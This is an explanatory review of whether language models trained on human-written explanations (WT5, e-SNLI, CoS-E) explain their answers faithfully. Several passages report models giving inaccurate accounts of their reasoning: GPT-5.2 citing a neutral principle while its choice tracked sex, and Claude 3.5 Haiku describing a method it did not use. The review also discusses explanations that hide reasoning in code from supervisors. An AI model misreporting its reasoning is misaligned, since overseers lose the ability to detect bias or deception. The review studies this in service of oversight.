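# Faithfulness of Models Trained to Explain Themselves from Human-Written Explanations

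## What is a self-rationalizing model, and when is its explanation faithful?

A self-rationalizing model is a language model trained on human-written examples to answer a question and explain its answer in a sentence or two of ordinary prose. Much of the research uses two datasets of such examples, e-SNLI (2018) and CoS-E (2019). The models' explanations often read well, but researchers call an explanation faithful only if it describes how the model reached its answer.

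### The two tasks

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added written explanations to a large collection of natural language inference problems. The task in each problem is to decide how a first sentence, the premise, relates to a second, the hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is true, contradiction if it cannot be true, and neutral if the premise leaves it open. For example, one problem has the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." The gold label, meaning the answer that the dataset counts as correct, is contradiction. A crowd worker wrote the gold explanation: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

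Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) did the same for multiple-choice questions that call for everyday knowledge in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, and named the result CoS-E. In one question, about what people want to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The right choice is "have fun", and the human explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

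To turn such items into a self-rationalizing model, researchers fine-tune. They take a model that has already learned to predict text from a great many web pages and train it further on inputs paired with the outputs they want. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, did this with T5, a Google model that takes text in and puts text out. Their input is the word "explain", the name of the task and the item itself. The target output is the label, then the marker "explanation:", then the human sentence. For the stick item, the target therefore begins with "contradiction explanation:" and goes on in the crowd worker's words. If $x$ is the input and $y_1, \dots, y_U$ are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the target, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so as to raise

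$$\sum_{i=1}^{U} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

across all the examples. The model then writes its own output for new items, one token at a time.

Self-rationalizing models write explanations of varying quality, as two real outputs show. In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a person about to bowl and the hypothesis describes a person napping on a couch. The 11-billion-parameter version of WT5 output "contradiction" and explained that nobody can nap and get ready to bowl at the same time, which is as good as what most people would write. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) fine-tuned a much smaller T5 in the same format. For the hamburger question, that model chose "have fun" and gave the explanation "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do." The answer is right, but the explanation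 mostly repeats it.

These are free-text explanations. The older alternative is an extractive explanation, which picks out words of the input. For a film review, highlighting "the acting was terrible" adequately explains a negative verdict. This works less well when the input doesn't contain the reason. Narang and colleagues give the sentence "the city government denied the protesters a permit because they feared violence". A reader knows that "they" means the government because governments sometimes fear violence from protesters, but the sentence doesn't state this. Similarly, the hamburger question doesn't mention that meals with friends are usually pleasant. Free text can supply the missing reason, but it's harder to check. A researcher can test whether highlighted words mattered by deleting them and seeing if the answer changes, which is harder to do with a general remark about hamburgers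 because it doesn't pick out specific words to delete.

Narang and colleagues were frank about the limits of their method. The model, they wrote, "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

### Faithful and plausible

The usual terms for this worry come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the reasoning the model used to reach its answer.

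An invented example shows that each can occur without the other. Take the premise "A man is playing the guitar on stage" and the hypothesis "The man is sleeping", and suppose that the model always outputs "contradiction". It might do so by comparing the sentences or by using a shortcut, which is a feature that correlates with the gold label in the dataset but isn't a valid reason for it. For example, Camburu and colleagues mention that the word "sleeping" appears mostly in contradictions in this collection of sentence pairs.

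| How the model reached "contradiction" | Explanation it produced | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It found the two activities incompatible | "Nobody can play the guitar while asleep." | Yes | Yes |
| It reacted to "sleeping" and ignored the premise | "Nobody can play the guitar while asleep." | Yes | No |
| It reacted to "sleeping" and ignored the premise | "The hypothesis contains the word 'sleeping'." | No | Yes |
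| It reacted to "sleeping" and ignored the premise | "Guitars are made of wood." | No | No |

The top two rows contain the same sentence, so someone who sees only the answer and the explanation can't tell the two rows apart. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want human ratings kept out of any evaluation of faithfulness. A person who rates the text is rating its plausibility. They also single out text generators that learn from human explanations, such as those in the CoS-E work, as a case where plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness.

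Whether the answer is correct doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful, either. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a wrong answer can come with a faithful explanation. If the premise were "A man lies in bed, snoring" and the model still output "contradiction", the explanation "the hypothesis contains the word 'sleeping'" would show a developer what caused the error.

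An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words played no part in any answer. Their later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem, on the ground that persuasion is an aim of whoever gives the explanation.

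### Naming the cause, and depending on the text

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two questions covered by the word "faithful". Explanatory faithfulness concerns whether the explanation reflects how the model decided, which in practice means whether it names the factors that drove the answer. Causal faithfulness concerns whether the answer depends on the explanation text, which is only possible if the text comes before the answer.

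Suppose a model in the WT5 format outputs "contradiction" because of the word "sleeping", and then writes "The hypothesis contains the word 'sleeping'." The explanation has explanatory faithfulness because it names the factor that led to the answer. It has no causal faithfulness because the model outputs the answer before the explanation, so deleting or rewriting the explanation would not change the answer.

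For the reverse case, suppose one model reads the two sentences and writes an explanation, and a second model sees only that explanation and gives the answer. The first model reacts to "sleeping" by writing "Nobody can play the guitar while asleep", and the second reads this and outputs "contradiction". The answer depends entirely on the explanation and changes if a different one is substituted. But the explanation leaves out that the first model was reacting to a single word of the hypothesis. Siegel and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model might come to use words differently from people, through gradual drift or as a kind of hidden code. The explanation would then determine the answer, but its ordinary meaning would not tell a reader why the model gave that answer.

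Papers often conflate causal and explanatory faithfulness. Siegel and colleagues themselves describe causal faithfulness as adding a criterion to explanatory faithfulness, although their appendix argues for measuring them separately. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) presents them as two separate questions. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) makes much the same distinction among tests of chain of thought, the step-by-step text that current models write before they answer.

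Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, instead combine four requirements: each step must be causally relevant, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the steps must disclose all the critical causes, and the reasoning must be sound. The soundness requirement fits awkwardly with the others because, as they concede, a model can reason badly, and an accurate account of bad reasoning would also be unsound. Read literally, their standard also rules out every explanation that comes after its answer, though such an explanation could still be faithful on the explanatory reading alone. Readers therefore learn little from the verdict "unfaithful" unless they know which definition of faithfulness was used.

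### Why there is no answer key

Accuracy is easy to measure against a dataset's gold labels, but no dataset has gold labels for faithfulness. The gold explanations can't fill this role, because crowd workers wrote them to explain why a label is right, not how a model chose it. Siegel and colleagues note that several justifications can be equally valid for one label, and that a model may rely on something else altogether, such as a spurious correlation.

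Nobody can fill in the missing column by hand because, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, if people understood the model, "interpretation would be unnecessary". The true entries would also differ from model to model. Cheah and colleagues observe that an added word that flips one model's answer may be irrelevant to another, and they had to build separate data for each combination of model and dataset. Further training can also change a model's decisions, and therefore what a faithful explanation would have to contain.

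Researchers therefore test consequences of faithfulness. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model does on related inputs, and it should mention an inserted word if that word changed the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assesses two patients for heart disease. The patients' profiles differ only in age, but the model's answers differ, so age affected the answers and a faithful explanation should mention it.

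Failing such a test is stronger evidence against an explanation's faithfulness than passing is for it. Jacovi and Goldberg remark that one counterexample can disprove faithfulness, while a proof might require checking every possible input. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) adds that a model could pass every behavioural test even if the computation that writes the explanation does not draw on what caused the answer.

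Failing a test is evidence that an explanation is unfaithful only if the test's assumptions hold. Many tests assume that a model treats similar inputs similarly when its reasoning is similar, or that each part of the input contributes independently. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that neither assumption holds for large language models. Removing a comma can change an answer, and a model may still predict a sentiment after every word that expressed it is deleted.

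Different tests can also contradict one another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for explanations that mark or score parts of the input. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's confidence when only the highlighted words remain, and a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those words are removed, and a large drop is good. In an invented example, the model starts at a confidence of 0.90. With highlight A, its confidence is 0.88 on the highlighted words alone and 0.85 without them. With highlight B, the figures are 0.60 and 0.30. A is better on sufficiency, with a drop of 0.02 against 0.30, but B is better on comprehensiveness, with a drop of 0.60 against 0.05. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general definition of faithfulness is incomplete, so each criterion depends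 on choices the definition leaves open. Their proof doesn't extend to free text, but there is little reason to expect more agreement there. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which covers free text and other forms, likewise finds that conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) provides a partial substitute for an answer key by using edited models, for which the researchers know which of two explanations is faithful. It counts how often a given test scores the faithful one higher. This helps compare tests, but it doesn't show what happened inside an unedited model.

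Most researchers treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, and some input will always reveal a mismatch between the two. They proposed asking how faithful explanations are for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) estimates how much each concept in a question affects the model's answer and how much the explanation implies that it does, then defines faithfulness as the alignment between the two.

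If faithfulness is a matter of degree, an explanation can also leave something out without being dishonest. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation is a compressed account, and that leaving out an influence isn't the same as misreporting the decision. Barez and colleagues agree that an explanation need not put every internal computation into words. But omission and misreporting can be hard to tell apart. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier Anthropic model, added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table of approximate sums, then described the schoolbook method of carrying digits. They class this explanation as incomplete, though one could as well call it false.

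### What a supervisor needs

A plausible explanation is enough when the reader is checking the model's answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that people treat a model's explanations as arguments to weigh up. A doctor, for example, can judge the case for a diagnosis on its merits, wherever it came from. But plausibility isn't enough for a reader who is checking how the model reached its answer.

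Siegel and colleagues have this second use in mind when they suggest that people could oversee models by scanning their explanations for racial or gender bias, deception or other unwanted behavior. If the explanations are merely plausible, the scan may find no bias even when the model is biased. Mayne and colleagues found a case in GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. They gave it a driving dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When they swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. A supervisor who read only the first explanation would have seen a reasonable principle and no mention of sex.

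## What does training on human-written explanations reward?

Fine-tuning on e-SNLI or CoS-E rewards a model for reproducing the gold label and a sentence that a crowd worker wrote to justify it. The worker saw the label before writing the sentence, and what they wrote does not depend on the model.

### How crowd workers wrote the explanations

The sentence pairs in e-SNLI come from SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, which has about 570,000 of them. Camburu and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and collected one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair. That comes to roughly 608,000 explanations. (The paper reports 6,325 workers and an average of 860 explanations each, which can't both be right, since they multiply to 5.4 million. An average of about 96 would fit.)

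Workers saw the premise, the hypothesis and the label, and had to explain why the label applied. They highlighted the words that seemed essential, then wrote an explanation using at least half of them. They had to highlight something in both sentences for a contradiction, but could highlight only words in the hypothesis for a neutral pair. An explanation of an entailment had to justify every part of the hypothesis that the premise doesn't contain, whereas one good reason was enough for the other two labels. The instructions asked for explanations that make sense on their own, so "Anyone can knit, not just women" was better than "It cannot be inferred they are women." The form rejected explanations under three tokens and any copy of the premise or hypothesis.

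Some workers got round these checks by pasting the two sentences into a stock phrase, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues listed these templates, searched the dataset for explanations close to one, and had workers redo the 11% they found. They also graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations by hand, giving partial credit to those that included only some of the required reasons. The final error rate was 9.62% overall, with 7.26% for neutral pairs, 9.38% for contradictions and 19.55% for entailments. Entailments were hard partly because workers had an incentive to keep explanations short and often gave one reason when several were needed. In many entailment pairs, the hypothesis also nearly repeats part of the premise, which leaves little to explain.

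Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 explanation datasets, note that Camburu and co-workers later found 28 common templates that remained in the cleaned data, each tied to one label. For example, "X is another form of Y" goes with entailment. Camburu's group called this a natural consequence of the task, and Wiegreffe and Marasović agree that template-like explanations aren't always uninformative. But the label alone predicts much of the wording, so a model that has just output "entailment" can produce much of the explanation by finding an X and a Y to fill the template.

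For CoS-E, Rajani and colleagues used questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset. Version 1.0 has 8,560 explained questions with three choices each, and v1.11 has 10,962 with five. Workers saw the question, the choices and the correct choice, and answered the prompt "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" Despite the wording, the "predicted output" was the dataset's correct answer, not a model's prediction. As with e-SNLI, workers highlighted words before writing their explanations. The form required at least four words and rejected bare copies of the question or choices, and the researchers replaced explanations like "[answer] is the only option that is correct". Only one worker explained each question. For some questions, workers argued by ruling out the wrong choices, which Rajani and colleagues took as a sign that people find many of the questions hard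 to reason about.

CoS-E had fewer controls than e-SNLI, which left it with bad explanations, especially in v1.11. Narang and colleagues found a question about what a girl thought boys had (answer: "cooties") with the explanation "american horror comedy film directed". Another question, about what you fill with ink to print (answer: "printer"), has the explanation "health complications". Wiegreffe and Marasović counted "health complications" 134 times in v1.11, variants of "this word is the most relevant" 522 times, and the misspelled "rivers flow trough valleys" 529 times, probably the work of one person. Together, these three phrases make up more than a tenth of the dataset. Wiegreffe and colleagues didn't see these problems in v1.0, so they ran their experiments on both versions.

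### What later datasets tried to repair

ECQA, a 2021 dataset, covers the same 10,962 questions as CoS-E v1.11. Its annotators listed facts in favor of the right choice and facts against each wrong one, then wrote a connected explanation. This addresses the empty and copied entries in CoS-E and gives reasons for preferring one choice to another, but the annotators still worked from the gold answer.

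Wiegreffe and Marasović identify a subtler weakness that better quality control doesn't fix. Researchers who ask people to explain a label someone else assigned are assuming that those people agree with it, but studies of natural language inference have found that they often don't. An unconvinced worker's explanation is "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess". Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend having the same person supply both the label and the explanation, or at least asking whether the explainer accepts the label. VCR, a dataset of questions about images, goes furthest in this direction by having one worker write the question, the answer and the reason for it. An explanation collected that way may well describe how a person decided, but it's no closer to describing how a model will decide.

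In *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, Abzianidze (2023) proposes replacing free-text explanations with proofs from LangPro, a theorem prover that proves a relation between two sentences by searching for a counterexample and failing to find one. To show that "many birds hover high" contradicts "few birds fly", LangPro assumes that both are true. Then either something hovers without flying, or "few" and "many" hold of the same things. Both are impossible, so the sentences contradict each other. Abzianidze estimates that existing datasets would yield at least 20,000 such proofs, which are easier to grade automatically than prose. Each proof is also a faithful explanation, in the full sense, of LangPro's answer. But the proofs would still come from outside any neural network trained on them, so the network could learn to write them without reasoning that way.

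### The WT5 recipe

WT5, the method of Narang and colleagues, needs no special architecture and no change to the usual loss:

1. Start from a pretrained T5 model. They used one with about 220 million parameters and one with about 11 billion.
2. Write each item as an input string. In the format that Wiegreffe and colleagues give for their version, the guitar example becomes `explain nli hypothesis: The man is sleeping. premise: A man is playing the guitar on stage.` For CoS-E, the string begins `explain cos_e question:` and lists each option after the word `choice:`.
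3. Write the target string, label first: `contradiction explanation: Nobody can play the guitar while asleep.`
4. Where an item has a label but no explanation, drop the word "explain" from the input and everything after the label from the target. The same model can then learn from both kinds of item.
5. Fine-tune until performance on held-out data starts to get worse, and keep the version with the highest label accuracy.
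6. For a new item, let the model write its output by picking the most probable token at each step.

Step 5 already leaves the explanations out of the choice of model. The training loss does include them. Write $x$ for the input, $a^*$ for the gold label and $e^*$ for the gold explanation. The loss on one item is the negative log-likelihood of the target string, which splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(a^* \mid x) \; - \; \log p_\theta(e^* \mid x, a^*)$$

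The first term is small when the model gives the gold label a high probability, and the second when it gives the human-written explanation a high probability. The second term is usually much larger, because a label has only a few tokens and an e-SNLI explanation averages about twelve. Camburu and colleagues found this imbalance in their 2018 model and settled on weights of 0.6 for the label and 0.4 for the explanation, whereas WT5 adds up the token losses without weighting them.

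The second term depends on the gold label $a^*$, not on the model's own answer. During training, the model always continues from the correct label, even on items it would get wrong.

### Equal loss for different reasons

A common reason for training on explanations, given by Abzianidze, is that having to produce one should further constrain how the model decides and keep it from learning irrelevant regularities. The loss above contains no such constraint. The target strings $a^*$ and $e^*$ were fixed when the crowd workers finished, so they don't depend on how the network computes its answer. Given these targets, the loss depends only on the network's output probabilities, so two networks that produce the same probabilities through different computations have the same loss.

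Consider three models on the guitar item, with invented probabilities. All of them give "contradiction" a probability of 0.90.

| How the model reaches "contradiction" | What it tends to write | Probability of the human sentence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| It compares the two sentences | "Nobody can play the guitar while asleep." | 0.05 | 3.10 |
| It reacts to "sleeping" | "Nobody can play the guitar while asleep." | 0.05 | 3.10 |
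| It reacts to "sleeping" | "The hypothesis contains the word 'sleeping'." | 0.0001 | 9.32 |

The loss in the first row is $-\ln 0.90 - \ln 0.05 = 0.11 + 3.00$, and the loss in the second row is the same. Training therefore does not favor the model that compares the sentences over the one that reacts to a single word.

The model in the last row describes its shortcut accurately, and its loss is three times as high as a result. The loss is indifferent to faithfulness, as people often say, when a model reasons as the crowd worker did, but it favors the unfaithful explanation when the model uses a shortcut. Training can then lower the loss from 9.32 to 3.10 by changing only what the model writes, not how it answers.

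The first term of the loss does discourage shortcuts somewhat. If the premise were "A man lies in bed, snoring", the gold label would be entailment, and a model that still output "contradiction" would incur a higher loss. But this would happen without any explanations, and the less often a shortcut fails, the less the loss discourages it.

Training also never shows the model an explanation of a wrong answer, because every target pairs the correct label with a reason why it is correct. When the trained model makes a mistake, it has to explain a label that it has never had to explain for a similar item. Its explanation can still be quite persuasive. In one example from Camburu and colleagues, three young men in hoods stand in a quiet street "facing the camera", the hypothesis is that they are posing for a picture, and the gold label is entailment. Their model output "neutral" and explained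 that being in the middle of a street doesn't mean that the men are posing. Camburu and colleagues concluded that the network chose "neutral" because it had missed the words "facing the camera". That may be what happened, but the network may also have chosen "neutral" for some other reason and then produced the same explanation, because people very often explain neutral pairs with sentences of the form "just because this, it doesn't mean that".

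Wiegreffe and Marasović suggest collecting explanations for labels other than the gold one. This would partly fill the gap, since the model would see explanations for wrong answers. But a worker who writes the best case for a wrong label isn't describing why a model chose it, and a model trained on such text might mostly learn to argue for any label.

Trained models may still explain themselves faithfully, but that faithfulness has to come from something other than the loss. One possible source is coincidence. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) compared models that imitate human explanations with models trained to follow instructions, and found that the imitated explanations were about as faithful, scoring highest on e-SNLI though not on ECQA. The paper suggests that when a problem has one natural solution and the model is good at the task, the model may well solve it as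 a person would, which would make a human-sounding explanation true. This is a real possibility for the guitar item. But as the paper points out, it is little help to someone looking for reasoning that people would not approve of, because in those cases the human-sounding explanation differs from the true one.

The alternative is to make the training target depend on the model. Cheah and colleagues base their training on how a model's decisions change when they alter its input, and contrast this with the more common practice of aligning explanations to external gold labels. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) builds its targets from words that an attribution method identifies as influential for the model. It calls these targets "pseudo-faithful" because nobody has the true explanations to train on.

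### Is the one-word model realistic?

SNLI gives such a model many opportunities because of how people made it. Workers received a photo caption as the premise and wrote a hypothesis to fit each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) shows how this affected their wording. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the contradiction, the worker wrote that she was "not" taking money for her sticks. For the neutral hypothesis, the worker invented a motive, that she sells them to provide for her family. For the entailed hypothesis, the worker wrote something vaguer than the premise, that there are at least three people on the dock. These are quick, sensible ways to do the job, but they leave clues to the label in the wording. A simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses, as unordered words and word pairs,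 got 67.0% of the labels right, while guessing would get about a third.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model that sees only the hypothesis. For this model, the words most typical of contradiction are "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". Its average confidence was 0.84 for contradiction, 0.62 for neutral and 0.58 for entailment, so models seem most likely to rely on a single word when the label is contradiction, as in the guitar example.

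A classifier that never sees the premise has to rely on giveaways in the hypothesis, but a model that sees both sentences can learn them too. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) gave RoBERTa, a widely used language model, premises that contained no useful information. RoBERTa did 23.3 percentage points better on hypotheses with known giveaways than on hypotheses without them, where its accuracy was below chance. This doesn't show how often it relies on giveaways when the premise is informative, since it could be using both the premise and the giveaways.

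Having language models write the data doesn't remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained a hypothesis-only classifier on SNLI and tested it on hypotheses that GPT-4 wrote. It scored 88% on these and 72% on SNLI itself, which suggests that GPT-4 reproduces the giveaways in human-written hypotheses more consistently than people do. The follow-up, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), reports that classifiers trained on one language model's data do much better on other language models' data than on SNLI, so the models may also share giveaways of their own.

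### Can a shortcut produce the explanation too?

Camburu and colleagues saw this danger in 2018 and thought explanations would help with it. They trained two separate LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text word by word, one to write explanations and the other to give the label, each from the hypothesis alone. On the first 100 test items, the label network got 66 right and the explanation network got 6.83, counting partial credit.

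Their reading is that guessing labels from shortcuts is easy, while writing correct explanations from them is about ten times harder, so correct explanations would be a sign that a model isn't merely relying on shortcuts. This makes sense, within limits. A network given only "The man is sleeping" has no information about a guitar, so it has no basis for the explanation "Nobody can play the guitar while asleep."

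But the same numbers also fit a less hopeful reading. They show that writing a correct explanation requires information from the premise, while predicting the label often doesn't. A model that sees both sentences could therefore choose its label from the word "sleeping" and use the premise only afterwards, to write the explanation. This is the model in the middle row of the table. Its correct explanation proves that it used the premise, but doesn't show whether the premise affected its answer.

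The experiment can't decide between these readings because it used two separately trained networks, and the question is about what happens inside a single network. The tenfold gap is also less impressive than it looks. A network that guesses at random gets about 33 labels in 100 right but practically no explanations. Models of the time also wrote weak explanations even with full information. A related model that saw both sentences gave correct explanations for only 34.68% of the items it labeled correctly, so some of the failures in the hypothesis-only test must come from the difficulty of writing any good explanation with a small LSTM. I still expect a large gap with a modern model, because it would also have no way to know about the guitar.

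### Do shared parameters tie the answer to the explanation?

Defenders of self-rationalizing models can answer the two-route story by arguing that the architecture encourages a connection between the label and the explanation, even if the loss doesn't require one. In WT5, a single network encodes the input once and uses that encoding to produce both. It also generates the label first, so the explanation can draw on it. If the network has already computed that the two activities are incompatible in order to answer, reusing that result in the explanation would take less computation than deriving something else, and training may well settle on reuse.

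This could be true, but sharing parameters allows the explanation to use what caused the answer without requiring it to. The same encoding also includes the guitar, which the explanation needs but the answer may not. The label adds only a narrow link, since it passes on that the answer was "contradiction" but not why. Wiegreffe and colleagues think a large network could feasibly learn to label and to imitate explanations equally well without relying on shared information, and they conclude that researchers have to test for a connection in each case. Their own tests found one in T5.

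Even when a model's answer and explanation are connected, the explanation may not show how the model reached the answer. In the guitar example, the word "sleeping" affects both the answer and the explanation, which has to mention being asleep. But the explanation still hides the fact that the premise played no role in the answer.

### What the human ratings of WT5 measured

The larger WT5 model did very well by the datasets' standards. It got 92.3% of the e-SNLI labels right, and raters approved of its explanations more often than the human-written ones it had learned from. Narang and colleagues took 100 examples from each dataset, showed each to five raters, and counted an explanation as good if most of the five approved. On e-SNLI, 90% of the model's explanations passed, compared with 78% of the human-written ones. On CoS-E, 30% of the model's explanations passed, compared with 16% of the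 human-written ones.

The CoS-E result reflects the data as much as the model, because raters rejected 84% of the gold explanations. A model that writes the most probable continuation will tend to leave out one-off nonsense such as the horror comedy, which may be why it did better than its training data. These percentages are fairly rough, since they come from only 100 examples per dataset.

Raters judged whether the explanation supported the model's answer, so they were rating plausibility. The model that reacts to "sleeping" and writes the crowd worker's sentence would easily satisfy these raters, and it also does well on the training loss.

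Narang and colleagues also compared explanations using BLEU, an automatic score of how many word sequences two texts share. On e-SNLI, the model's explanations matched the gold explanations more closely (33.7) than human explanations matched one another (22.5). The researchers thought the model had picked up "spurious characteristics" of the gold explanations, meaning patterns particular to the dataset, and didn't conclude that its explanations were better.

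A model can learn to write explanations like these from few examples. Narang and colleagues kept all the labels but removed most of the explanations from the training data. With just 100 explanations left, the e-SNLI model still had a higher BLEU score than the best earlier system, which had trained on all of them. On CoS-E, the score hardly changed, and the researchers thought the explanations looked as good as those of the fully trained model. These models had learned to answer almost entirely from items without explanations. Explaining may therefore be largely a style of writing that a pretrained model can add to whatever it does to answer. More generously, the pretrained model could also have already had the relevant reasons and needed only a few examples of how to state them.

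A further experiment makes the first idea a little more likely. Narang and colleagues trained a model to explain e-SNLI items and to answer CoS-E questions without explaining them, then asked it to explain its CoS-E answers. It did so for most questions after they made two changes. They formatted the CoS-E questions as inference problems, replacing "cos_e" with "nli" and "question:" with "premise:", and they added the three inference labels to the e-SNLI inputs as a list of choices. Without both changes, the model didn't learn to explain CoS-E answers at all. Narang and colleagues themselves described WT5 as "only a surface-level improvement of interpretability".

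## Does explaining before answering make the explanation faithful?

WT5 generates the label before the explanation, so the explanation can't affect the label. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes reversing the order to make faithful explanations more likely, since the answer could then depend on the explanation. Whether this works depends on what else the model can use to produce the answer.

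### Four designs

Write $x$ for the input, $a$ for the answer and $e$ for the explanation.

| Design | How the model gets $e$ | How the model gets $a$ | What the answer can depend on besides the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict-then-explain | from $x$ and $a$ | from $x$ | The input only. The explanation doesn't exist yet. |
| Explain-then-predict, input hidden (a pipeline) | from $x$ | from $e$ | Nothing about the item, except the list of choices if the question is multiple-choice |
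| Explain-then-predict, input visible | from $x$ | from $x$ and $e$ | Anything in the input |
| One model, one sequence, explanation first | from $x$ | from $x$ and $e$ | Anything in the input, and whatever the network computed internally while it wrote the explanation |

(One model can also write a single sequence with the label first, as WT5 does, which makes it a case of predict-then-explain.)

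Suppose the explanation "Nobody can play the guitar while asleep" is deleted from the guitar example. A predict-then-explain model has already answered, so its answer doesn't change. The second half of a pipeline sees only the explanation, so it now has to guess. A model that can still see the premise and hypothesis may answer from those, and it may have been doing so before the deletion.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also sorts designs by how the answer and explanation depend on each other, but it treats models that learn both in a shared architecture as a separate family. It notes that this sharing can make answers and explanations more consistent. However, an explanation can support the right label without giving the model's reason for choosing it.

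### The first comparison

Camburu and colleagues tested both orders, answering first and explaining first, on e-SNLI in 2018. Their answer-first model turns the premise and the hypothesis into two lists of numbers. A classifier predicts a label from these numbers, and an LSTM then generates the explanation from the same numbers, with the label supplied as the first word. For the explain-first model, they removed the classifier and trained the LSTM to explain each pair without a label. A second network, trained separately, then predicted the label from the explanation alone. They also built an explain-first version with attention, which lets the model use individual words from the two sentences as it generates the explanation.

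| Model | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explanation first | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explanation first, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Explaining first lowered accuracy by a little over two points, but the version with attention nearly doubled the share of correct explanations. Camburu and colleagues concluded that when the explain-first model gets a label right, we have more reason to trust that it does so "for the right reasons".

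The models' explanation scores are harder to compare than the table makes them look. The researchers hand-graded the explanations for the first 100 test items and counted only those with a correct label (80 for the answer-first model), so each percentage has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. They also chose the answer-first version with the highest label accuracy but the explain-first versions with the lowest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the human-written text. As they acknowledge, this in effect selected one model for answering and the others for explaining. About half of the improvement also came from attention, which the answer-first model didn't have.

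The advantage disappeared with stronger networks. In *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar (2020) rebuilt the explain-first pipeline from pretrained models and compared it with an answer-first system made of the same parts. Five annotators judged the explanations for the first 100 test items. Among correctly labeled items, they accepted 92.5% of the pipeline's explanations and 90.4% of the answer-first system's. The answer-first system labeled more of the test set correctly (91.5% against 86.2%), so it produced more good explanations overall.

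In any case, grades like these measure plausibility, so the case for faithfulness has to rest on the design itself.

### The label in the wording

A pipeline that hides the input from its second network works only if the explanation is enough to predict the label. In e-SNLI it usually is, and the second network of Camburu and colleagues recovered 96.83% of the labels from gold explanations alone. They considered the design sensible for their dataset for this reason, but warned that this doesn't hold in general.

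Their example has the premise "A woman is in the park". The label is entailment if the hypothesis is "A person is in the park" and contradiction if it is "There is no person in the park". "A woman is a person" correctly explains both labels. A network that receives only this explanation has to give both pairs the same label, so it gets at least one wrong, however well it reasons. The first network could prevent the error by writing, for the second pair, that there "cannot be no person in the park" if a woman is there. This makes the label easy to tell, but the reason is still that women are people. The longer explanation mainly adds a phrasing that marks the pair as a contradiction.

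Kumar and Talukdar turn this into an objection to the whole design. The first network has learned to write explanations of the correct label, so to explain why a pair is a contradiction, it must already have inferred that it is one. Crowd workers also phrase their explanations differently for different labels, and a network that imitates them will do the same. The second network can therefore get the label from the phrasing without using the meaning. On this view the pipeline is effectively predict-then-explain, and the explanation may have nothing to do with how the first network inferred the label. As support they cite later work by Camburu's group, which found that a system of this kind tends to generate inconsistent explanations.

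One output from Camburu and colleagues fits this account well. The premise describes a doctor and her assistant looking through medical manuals, and the hypothesis is that a man is eating a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The explain-first model without attention wrote that a person can't be looking at "a medical and a book at the same time". This doesn't support any label, and it doesn't mention the sandwich, but the second network still correctly output "contradiction". *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues, 2022) lists "cannot" do one thing and another "at the same time" as a standard pattern for contradictions in e-SNLI, so the phrase alone was probably enough for the network to choose that label.

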